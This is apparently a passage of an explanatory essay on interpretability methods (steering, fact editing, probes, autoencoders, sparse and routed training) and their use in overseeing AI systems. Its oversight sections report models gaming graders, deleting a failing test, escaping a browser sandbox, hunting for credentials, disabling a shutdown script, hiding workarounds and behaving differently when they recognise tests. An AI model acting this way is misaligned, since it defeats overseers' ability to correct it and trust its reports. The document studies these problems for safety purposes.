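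Still, the ten entries affect behaviour in different ways rather than acting as a single switch. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with an entry for satire did produce factual errors. No single entry reproduced the mix of bad behaviours seen in any fine-tuned model. The team also chose the ten for their effect on behaviour, so other changes inside the models may contribute. They already knew which behaviour to look for, could easily provoke it, and were comparing models separated by only brief fine-tuning.

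Ordinary fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code cut malicious answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. But after longer fine-tuning, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the spread of the bad behaviour more than it suppressed the original fault, which would not have been clear from the test questions alone.

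### Side effects that run one way

Steering can raise the average score while failing on many prompts. If it raises the score by one point on 70 prompts and lowers it by one point on 30, the average still rises by 0.4 points. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made steering directions from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but their effects varied widely between inputs and were often the opposite of what was intended. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. An engineer can check this similarity in advance.

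Evidence on how well steering works on unfamiliar inputs is mixed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering often generalised poorly even to slightly reworded prompts. Yang and colleagues tested methods prepared in English on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often survived, but the side effects grew, and answers became less fluent and less relevant. Translation leaves the request unchanged, so it may be an easier test than a new kind of request. In either case, an engineer can't assume that side effects will be the same size on unfamiliar prompts as those measured on familiar ones.

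Side effects are also more common than a short list of tests would reveal. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the results on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 when steering in random directions. A single pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

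Engineers often compare two steering directions and assume that dissimilar ones won't interfere. In this study, similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that steering towards one behaviour can affect a second differently from how steering towards the second affects the first, and no measure that gives each pair a single number can predict both effects. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

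Ong and colleagues got better forecasts of side effects by estimating how steering at one layer changes the activations a few layers later, then reading the result with probes. They trained both steps on the model's ordinary activity, without steering it. For side effects it flagged as large, the method correctly predicted whether they would be increases or decreases 68% to 78% of the time. The method would help an engineer decide what to test, but it's wrong too often to replace the tests.

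### Editing a stored fact

Steering works only while software is altering the activations. Editing the weights, as VPD's developers did by hand for emoticons, changes the model permanently. Most research on such edits concerns facts, such as who holds an office or where a building stands.

The usual approach treats an MLP as a lookup table. The words for the subject, say "Eiffel Tower", produce a pattern of neuron activations, k, called the key. The MLP's output matrix W turns the key into Wk, which carries information about the subject to later layers. The engineer works out an output t that would make the model say "Rome" instead of "Paris", and then changes the matrix so that k produces t. The simplest such change is

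W′ = W + (t − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly t, so the edit succeeds on its own key. For a different key q, the new output is

W′q = Wq + (t − Wk)(k · q) / (k · k)

If both keys have length one and their overlap k · q is 0.2, the other fact receives a fifth of the change meant for the Eiffel Tower. Only facts whose keys are at right angles to k are unaffected. Practical methods choose the update to protect other common keys, but superposition makes some overlap hard to avoid.

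Researchers choose which layer to edit by causal tracing, a form of patching that measures which layers' activations most affect the answer. They expect an edit to work best where the model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this and found that, after accounting for the choice of layer, the tracing results for a fact explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success. An edit can therefore work even if researchers are wrong about where the model stores the fact. This doesn't matter to engineers who only want a new answer, but a successful edit doesn't prove that they have found the fact.

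### Whether the rest of the model follows

A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome would also change their mind about which country it is in and how to travel there. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether language models do the same, on about 5,000 edits. Methods that change the weights score below 50% on these related facts, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), and methods that put the new fact in the prompt do better.

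*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) used a harder test, which checked whether a model uses an implanted fact in reasoning several steps removed from it, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it in the same way as facts it learned normally. Edits to specific mechanisms failed this test, and so did simple prompting. Prompting's better result on RippleEdits may mean that a model can draw the next conclusion from a statement in its prompt without keeping to that statement when challenged.

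Fine-tuning a model on many invented documents that take a fact for granted often implanted the fact, although facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile. The documents may work because they mention the fact in many contexts. If a model uses different parts to answer different kinds of question about the same fact, as Elhelo and colleagues found, an edit made through one kind of question may leave the answers to other kinds unchanged.

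Some edits fail to change even the fact they target. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual way of scoring edits with one closer to real use. On one set of questions, the more realistic scoring lowered the success rate of ROME, a widely used method that edits a single layer, from 96% to 74%. It lowered the success rate of MEND, another editing method, from 97% to 29%.

### Predicting what an edit will disturb

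The formula for an edit suggests that editing one fact should do more damage to another when their activations overlap more. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested a version of this idea on three models and five editing methods. For each fact, they recorded the activations at the last word of the subject, in the last layer that causal tracing had picked out. They then compared the overlap between each pair of facts with how much editing one changed the model's output on the other.

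Editing a fact did more damage to facts that overlapped with it more. The rank correlation between overlap and damage was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for an earlier method that needs far more memory. In GPT-J, the fact about Audrey Hepburn's birthplace overlapped strongly with more than 1,200 of the 11,427 facts in the collection. Many strong overlaps were between facts about different people, so checking only other facts about Hepburn after an edit would miss most of the facts at risk.

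These correlations may be somewhat inflated. Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of damage, which tends to produce a higher correlation than random pairs would. For Llama 3, the main comparison gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the overall shift in output, but a layer-by-layer analysis that the paper describes as using the same pairs gives 0.62 to 0.71. They also stress that the correlation does not show that overlap causes the damage.

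Even the lower figures look much better than the 23% that similarity explained for steering, partly because the two studies tried to predict different things. Baser and colleagues predicted only the size of a disturbance, which can be estimated from similarity, while Ong and colleagues also needed to predict whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. An edit also acts mainly when its own key or a similar one appears, whereas steering acts on every token, and its effects can spread in more ways.

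But overlap may not be the whole explanation. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected, rather than which one they steered. Some facts may likewise be easy to disturb with almost any edit. Researchers could check by editing many unrelated facts and seeing whether the same other facts are disturbed each time. If they are, overlap would matter less than the correlations suggest, and an engineer would do better to keep a list of fragile facts and test them after every edit.

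## Using internal evidence to oversee AI systems

Overseers can read a model's activations, without changing them, to learn things its outputs don't reveal. Developers do this to monitor models in use, to check training runs and to test models before release. Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which publishes reports called system cards with its models. So the company that built the models also chose most of the tests and used its own models to grade many of the results.

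### Probes as alarms

Researchers first used probes to find where a network holds information. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how later work turned them into monitors for misuse, high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. Probes are attractive mainly because they require little extra computation. The model has already computed its activations, so a linear probe adds only a weighted sum, while a second language model would have to process the whole conversation again.

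Probes can also be accurate. In a preliminary comparison on a set of harmful and harmless prompts, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes on a Gemma model with 27 billion weights beat three commercial language models used as monitors, including GPT-4o mini. The probes also beat smaller classifiers built for safety. They may have done better partly because they were trained on labelled examples, which a general-purpose model working from instructions doesn't get.

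A monitor can score high in such a comparison and still be a poor alarm. On the usual ranking scale, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1, a monitor that scores 0.998 still ranks about 2,000 of every million harmless conversations above a harmful one, on average.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a detector that scores 0.998 may rely on something that merely accompanies malicious content, not on the content itself. It also cites a monitor for AI agents that scored 0.94 at prediction but could make the agents less successful once its warnings triggered interventions. Developers therefore have to test the whole alarm policy, including the threshold and what happens after an alert.

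One sensible policy is to have a probe screen every conversation and a larger model review the ones it flags. If the probe flags 1% of conversations, the larger model has 99% fewer conversations to review. But the larger model never reviews the harmful conversations that the probe misses, so the probe's threshold should be low, even though this produces many false alarms.

### Searching training runs for warning signs

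A probe tests for a single chosen property. In April 2026, Anthropic described a broader search in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected customers. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and picked out dictionary entries for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score in training).

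Software then sampled records of the model's training and flagged those in which an entry was more active than in about 99% of a comparison set. A Claude model grouped the flagged records and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model in training was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

In one flagged record, an entry for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched the computer for files describing how its work would be graded. In another, entries for snooping and bypassing security were active when the model, which was supposed to work in a web browser, found a way to run system commands instead. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that this search of the records revealed. It never trained the model directly on the entries' activations. Doing so could have taught the model to suppress them without changing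 its behaviour.

The search helps people decide what to read, but it can't measure how often a model misbehaves, because a threshold set at the top 1% flags some records even when all of them are harmless.

Nor does an active entry reveal which way it pushes the model. In one coding session, the model hunted through a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given, and an entry for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strongly amplifying this entry made the model refuse to continue. Suppressing it also reduced the hunting, but in those runs the model did the task by ordinary means and never considered the risky approach. Anthropic suggests that the entry represents both the action and a negative judgement of it. An overseer who assumed that more of a "bad" feature means more bad behaviour would have made the wrong prediction.

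### Turning activations into sentences

People still have to interpret a dictionary entry. A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with written explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the method in May, although the company had already used an earlier version on Mythos Preview. It requires two modified copies of the model under study:

activations x → verbalizer → text → reconstructor → x̂

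The verbalizer writes an explanation of the activations at one token, and the reconstructor predicts those activations from the explanation alone. Training rewards both when the prediction is close to the original activations.

This objective rewards text that identifies the activations, even if the text isn't true. One explanation claimed that a passage contained the words "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. If the verbalizer wrote about a white jacket whenever the activations represented winter clothing, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase stood for, and the score would stay high. People can catch a false claim about a passage by reading the passage, but they can't check a claim about the model's unspoken reasoning this way.

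The explanations often sound like an inner monologue, partly because of the training. Dubach (2026) points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that Anthropic started the training with texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a model's thoughts would sound like. A penalty then kept later explanations close to that style. A theme that recurs across many tokens is therefore better evidence than a single vivid sentence, and Anthropic also looks for confirmation from other methods.

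The company tested the method with an auditing game. It trained a small Claude model to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor then tried to identify the motivation. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

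The method helps, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. But in a real audit, nobody would know which of the ten answers was right, and attempts with the same tool would probably share some mistakes.

So far, the method has been of most practical use in investigating particular incidents. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, the explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. In a training task, Mythos Preview had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. It deleted a test file that its fix had broken. Its written reasoning never mentioned grading, but explanations of about 10% of the tokens did, including worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

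No dictionary entry for awareness of a grader was active in that record. Anthropic trusts the explanations because so many agreed, and suspects that the dictionary was too small to have such an entry. But the company didn't test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did. The explanations also take far more compute than a probe, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each set of activations, so they are impractical for monitoring a whole training run.

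### Whether a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks artificial, but they can also represent this in their activations without writing it. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for such cases. In a test of whether a Claude model would take destructive actions while programming, the autoencoders' explanations of its activations showed signs 16% of the time that it recognized the test, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to let the company use for training.

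Anthropic graded each of Mythos Preview's turns in simulated safety scenarios for signs that the model thought it was being tested, excluding scenarios that mentioned testing. It found no signs in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%, though the model mostly didn't put this suspicion in writing. Of about 2,700 turns from real programming work by Anthropic staff, only seven showed signs that the model thought it was being tested but didn't say so.

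The comparison makes it less likely that the verbalizer describes everything as a test. But the simulated scenarios included shutdown threats and a request to buy enriched uranium, which rarely come up in ordinary programming. The verbalizer might describe any dramatic conversation as a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that false positives could be more common in high-stakes real use. A separate probe for test recognition was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's explanations.

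Steering can show whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cites Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview. It subtracted three directions linked to recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. It used the greatest steering strength at which strange output remained rare. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted help doing harm, but the rate stayed below that of the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Steering with random directions had smaller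 or insignificant effects, so the disturbance caused by steering probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview, uses these results to argue that test recognition probably didn't hide serious problems. Anthropic relies more on records of the model's real work inside the company, where there was no test to recognise. It also concedes that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal hidden misalignment, and it didn't use steering in its most realistic test set-ups.

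In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, also recognised tests at significant rates, sometimes without writing that it had. Anthropic's analyses of the model's internals indicated that it represented some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

### The J-space

Overseers would have less to inspect if models kept the contents of their deliberate reasoning in one small set of activations. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence for something like this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compare their finding to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate thought, while most processing remains automatic.

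Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the average effect of an activation on later outputs across many contexts. In outline, the score for a word is

score(word) ≈ (average slope of the word's output score with respect to h) · h

where h is the list of activations at one point in the network. If raising one activation by 1 raises the output score for "France" by 0.4 on average, and that activation is now 3, it contributes 1.2. Averaging over contexts picks out concepts that the model could express in many situations, whether or not it is about to express them in this one. The researchers call the set of representations found this way the J-space.

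According to Anthropic, representations in the J-space causally affect performance on reasoning tasks, although they are smaller in magnitude than others. Once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When Anthropic's team blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which tests the tool but not the larger claims about Claude.

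The blocking experiment also suggests that a monitor of the J-space might miss harmful behaviour that had become automatic, since fluent speech, grammar and simple recall hardly use the J-space. Anthropic's risk report concludes that deliberately doing slightly worse work on safety research is probably simple enough for a model to do without written reasoning. It might not need the J-space either. The lens is more promising for catching plans with several steps, but an overseer would still have to measure how many it catches.

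### Why absence is harder to show

One confirmed case is enough to establish that a model has a harmful mechanism. An investigator who finds a suspicious feature can look for examples, intervene and check whether the behaviour changes. This method can't confirm that a model has no harmful mechanism, because an investigator who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place or missed what was there.

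The strength of a negative result depends on how much of the model remains unexplained. Suppose an inspector starts with a 10% suspicion that a harmful mechanism exists, and the tools would detect 90% of such mechanisms in the part of the model they explain and none elsewhere. Let q be the chance that the mechanism, if it exists, lies in the explained part. After a search that finds nothing, the remaining suspicion is

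0.1 × (1 − 0.9q) / [0.1 × (1 − 0.9q) + 0.9]

| Share unexplained | Where the mechanism would be | q | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Equally likely anywhere | 0.65 | 4.4% |
| 5% | Equally likely anywhere | 0.95 | 1.6% |
| 5% | Mostly in the unexplained part | 0.10 | 9.2% |

The 35% in the first row is the share of variance that the weakest of Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries left unexplained in 2024. Reducing it to 5% helps considerably if harmful mechanisms are spread evenly, but hardly at all if they are concentrated in the part still unexplained.

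There are reasons to expect such concentration. A mechanism with a rare trigger adds almost nothing to the average variance, so a dictionary can easily lack an entry for it. Training can also select for hidden mechanisms. Anthropic notes that if training penalises visible misbehaviour, any that survives is more likely to be careful or covert. Training a model against an internal detector could similarly favour mechanisms the detector misses.

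Testing behaviour has a similar weakness because it can miss rare problems. Anthropic's automated monitoring found Mythos Preview being dishonest about its workarounds, or trying to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of its responses during internal use. At a rate of two in a million, a random sample of 10,000 responses would contain no examples about 98% of the time.

Developers can estimate how much their audits miss by planting a fault and having investigators search for it. In the most recent of four such exercises, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs in computer code, but only after it had used the same external memory file over several sessions. The audit missed this behaviour, but ordinary monitoring of the model's actions detected the bugs, which is a good reason to use methods that fail in different ways. Audits had found the planted faults in all three earlier exercises,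 although only one of those models had been extensively optimised to be hard to catch.

From this evidence, Anthropic concludes with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would raise the risks assessed. It accepts that narrow faults, such as a backdoor planted through the training data, would be especially hard to find. The conclusion depends partly on the model's limited ability to keep secrets, so it would be weaker for a more capable model studied with the same interpretability tools.

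### How much understanding oversight needs

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the search for detailed explanations was a mistake from the start. They compare neural networks to the weather, a complex system whose behaviour arises from huge numbers of weak interactions and which meteorologists study without tracking individual molecules. Large models have terabytes of weights, and a model that could be explained in a paragraph probably wouldn't have needed to be so large. Shorter explanations also leave out unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

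They also point to the field's record. A popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a classifier gave nearly the same pictures when researchers randomised layers of the network. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on different text. DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in a model with 70 billion weights, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

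Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers that biologists keep studying systems they didn't design and can't fully observe. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study. The argument about compression is also weaker than it seems, because an overseer may need to explain only one decision or one dangerous ability, and that explanation can take far less space than the whole model. That argument remains strong against certifying that a model contains nothing harmful.

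Hendrycks and Hiscott support looking inside models, but they favour representation engineering, which finds directions in the activations for broad properties such as honesty and uses them to monitor or steer the model. They therefore disagree with mechanistic researchers about the level of description to use. But a single direction for honesty is also a compressed description of the model, so it can miss unusual cases, as a circuit can.

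Nanda's team judges its methods on safety-related tasks and tries the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini model disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they told the model that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing its work, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

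This approach is limited because people can only build tasks for dangers they can already imagine and reproduce. The team gives the example of a lie detector that could score perfectly on statements like "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. Its answer is to keep trying to break its own tests and to replace them when they stop measuring what matters. That is a reasonable way to improve detectors, but it doesn't provide a way to certify that no unforeseen mechanism exists.

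In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for trying to understand networks completely. He compares current methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Future systems may differ greatly from today's, and a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

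Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal by testing written explanations and circuits on the model itself. But he reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures available. He takes this to mean that the field has room to improve. It also suggests that any oversight based on full understanding is far off.

The best objection to Gao is in a reader's comment on his essay. It argues that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, you have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would invalidate the answer, which requires understanding almost every detail of the model. Accepting strong but imperfect arguments makes the goal more realistic, but it also makes it less clear how the ambitious approach differs from the practical one.

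Another reader replies that internal warning signals may not stay useful for as long as an understanding of what causes the bad behaviour. Once developers act on a signal, they create pressure for models to avoid triggering it. Developers who understand the cause can correct it instead of suppressing the signal. This seems to me the strongest case for pursuing deeper understanding, though it depends on research that hasn't yet succeeded on a large model.

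Potts, who is sympathetic to the field, concedes that it has produced the fewest results in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, the fix didn't involve analysing circuits or activations, and neither did the discovery. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 case is closer to the kind of success he found lacking, because behavioural tests had begun to fail and a simple internal intervention partly repaired them.

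### What a safety framework does with the evidence

Anthropic wrote its risk report on Mythos Preview to implement version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. The report therefore shows how much an actual decision about a model depends on internal evidence.

Interpretability evidence counts for fairly little in Anthropic's risk assessment. Anthropic considers six ways the model could cause serious harm from inside the company, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself elsewhere. For each, it lists the factors that reduce the risk and rates them weak or moderate. The factors include monitoring, computer security and the model's probable lack of any tendency to try. Interpretability evidence contributes only indirectly, by supporting the last of these. Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by the limited investigation of its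 recent models' internals.

That weighting fits the evidence, because a detector that missed a planted fault, or a verbalizer that sometimes invents details, can support a case built on other grounds but isn't enough on its own. The weighting also means that better interpretability would not automatically change the verdict, since the report sets no score that an internal test must reach.

Outsiders have limited ways to check the internal evidence. Anthropic removed some passages from the public report and shares them with its own staff and some external reviewers. It has released natural language autoencoders for several open models, so other researchers can test the method, but the public can't run it on Mythos Preview. A framework that gave internal evidence more weight would need to let independent inspectors plant faults in a copy of the model and publish how many of those faults the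 tools found.

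## Training networks so that they come apart cleanly

Researchers use the methods discussed so far to look for parts in a network that has already been trained. Developers could instead train the network so that its parts are easier to separate. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, mostly on small models, and each requires extra computing power or labelled data, or makes the network less capable.

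### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has a weight for every number in the residual stream, so tracing what affects it means checking thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers whose neurons each have only a few connections. After every update, the training software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Having so few connections makes a model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

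The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks that each require choosing between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. For each task, they fixed all activations outside a circuit at their averages and searched for the smallest circuit that could still reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicts code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model also badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

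The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit led to a testable prediction. The model has to write two closing brackets at the end of a list inside another list, but only one at the end of a simple list. To detect nesting, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head responds if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly detects a nested list. Two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list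 for a simple one. The full model, with nothing removed, did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An inspector would want this kind of prediction from a circuit because it exposed a fault on inputs outside the original task.

The team found these circuits by choosing a task first. Ideally, someone could find them by following connections through the model without knowing what to look for. That is easier when the parts have few connections:

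| Task | Parts interpreted | Connections to the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Match a quotation mark | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Close a nested list | 6 channels | 283 |
| Track a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic about tracing the first circuit this way, but think the other two would be difficult to trace. Their description of the nested-list circuit leaves out parts that have another 1,217 connections.

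Small circuits can also be misleading. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the experiment on models trained on simple stories, and again sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But it also finds a circuit of about 30 parts that does a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, with more than 95% accuracy, although nothing in the stories teaches this rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" takes about 10 parts.

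In another test, the author ran the search 100 times on sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The last word should match the sex of the first person named. The two people were of opposite sexes in every sentence, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the opposite of the second person's sex. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both people were of the same sex, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

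The search can remove whatever competes with the answer, as happened with VPD's six-piece circuit for "The princess lost". The post attributes the problem to the search, not to sparse training. Its experiments also set removed activations to zero, which may be less faithful than setting them to their averages, as OpenAI did. The nested-list circuit has better support than most because the team checked the circuit's predictions on the full model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides some evidence that doesn't depend on finding circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights have individual explanations that pass its tests, unlike the weights of dense models.

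Sparse models are easier to understand, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips have specialised units that multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, and scattered weights can't make good use of them. On the H100 chip, these units do about 989 trillion calculations a second, and the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. The team sees room for improvement but doesn't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

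They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. At each layer, one map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. The team calls these maps bridges and trained them so that a computation that starts in one model and finishes in the other still gives the dense model's predictions. In one test, they changed a signal in the sparse model from "double quotation mark" to "single" and used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make the dense model write a colon at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. This evidence is limited to two edits in four-layer models, and a bridged sparse model, like a transcoder, can use different methods from the model it is meant to explain.

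### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

A developer who wants a model without knowledge of biological weapons may not need to understand the rest of the model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes deciding before training where a model will store a particular kind of knowledge. The model processes every text as usual, but texts about that subject update only the part set aside for it. After training, the developer deletes that part.

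Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that acts directly on the weights. The usual update becomes

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

where m is 1 or 0, depending on the weight and the text. To remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block. They trained the model on English Wikipedia, treating its articles in three ways:

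| Article | Reserved weights during processing | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | In use | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as another subject | Set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled | In use | All |

Setting the reserved weights to zero on some articles trains the model to work without them.

A simpler option is to leave biology articles out of the training data. But articles on medicine or the environment also contain biology, and leaving those out too deprives the model of other knowledge. Shilov and colleagues compared their routed model with models trained on data filtered in each of these two ways. At any given level of general ability, the routed model was the worst at predicting text about biology, as intended. Its general ability was slightly lower than an ordinary model's, as if it had been trained with about 5% or 6% less compute.

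Routing can handle unlabelled biology because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned from labelled biology, they also reduce the model's errors on unlabelled biology, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. In one experiment, the team confined updates for the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", although the team had not routed those words. Increasing it made the model write about California.

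Some knowledge still leaks into the other weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) left unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked.

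The knowledge is also hard to restore. The Wikipedia model needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology to reach an ordinary model's level, and so did a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training by a leading method needed only 13 million.

Deleting part of a network can also damage its other abilities. In 2024 experiments on a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to viruses, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so it harmed general ability more. The team then retrained the model briefly on ordinary text and two of the biology texts, which reduced the increases to 0.18 on hazardous biology and 0.03 on ordinary text. The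 later version should need less repair, because part of the model's training is already done without the reserved weights.

Routing offers developers a way to vouch that a model lacks one capability without fully explaining how the model works, but they have to choose that capability before training. A user could also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, because models this small are too weak for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

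### Named experts and named concepts

Developers can also build separate parts into a network's design. In 2021, Gururangan and colleagues did this with DEMix, a mixture of experts in which they assigned experts to subjects. By switching off the expert for a subject, they could approximate a model that had never trained on that subject. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the router learns whatever division of the tokens lowers the loss, so the experts need not match any subject a person would name.

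This depends heavily on the labels, as Cloud and colleagues found when they trained such a model on children's stories. One expert handled stories that mentioned forests or trees, and another handled the rest. Removing the forest expert made the model worse at forest stories when all of them were labelled correctly, but better at them when some labels were missing. The general expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories and from far more text overall, so it handled forest stories better than the forest expert did. Absorption didn't help, because the two experts never worked on the same story.

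Experts that share the work can each do the job they are named for with much less labelling. The team trained an agent to move around a grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and wanted it to go only to diamonds. The training software could identify some squares but not others, and the agent's inputs showed which squares the software could identify. When the team rewarded the agent for reaching any square except an identified ghost, it learned to avoid identified ghosts but go to nearby unidentified ones.

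In the routed version, the agent had one expert for diamonds and one for ghosts. Whenever the software could identify the square the agent reached, only the matching expert learned from that game. With only the diamond expert in use, the agent then headed for diamonds whether or not the software could identify them. With 5% of squares identifiable, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many identifiable squares.

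Another design, the concept bottleneck model, bases its predictions on concepts that people have named. A model for identifying birds might first score features such as "red wings" and "hooked beak", then choose a species from those scores alone. A person can read the scores and correct any that are wrong.

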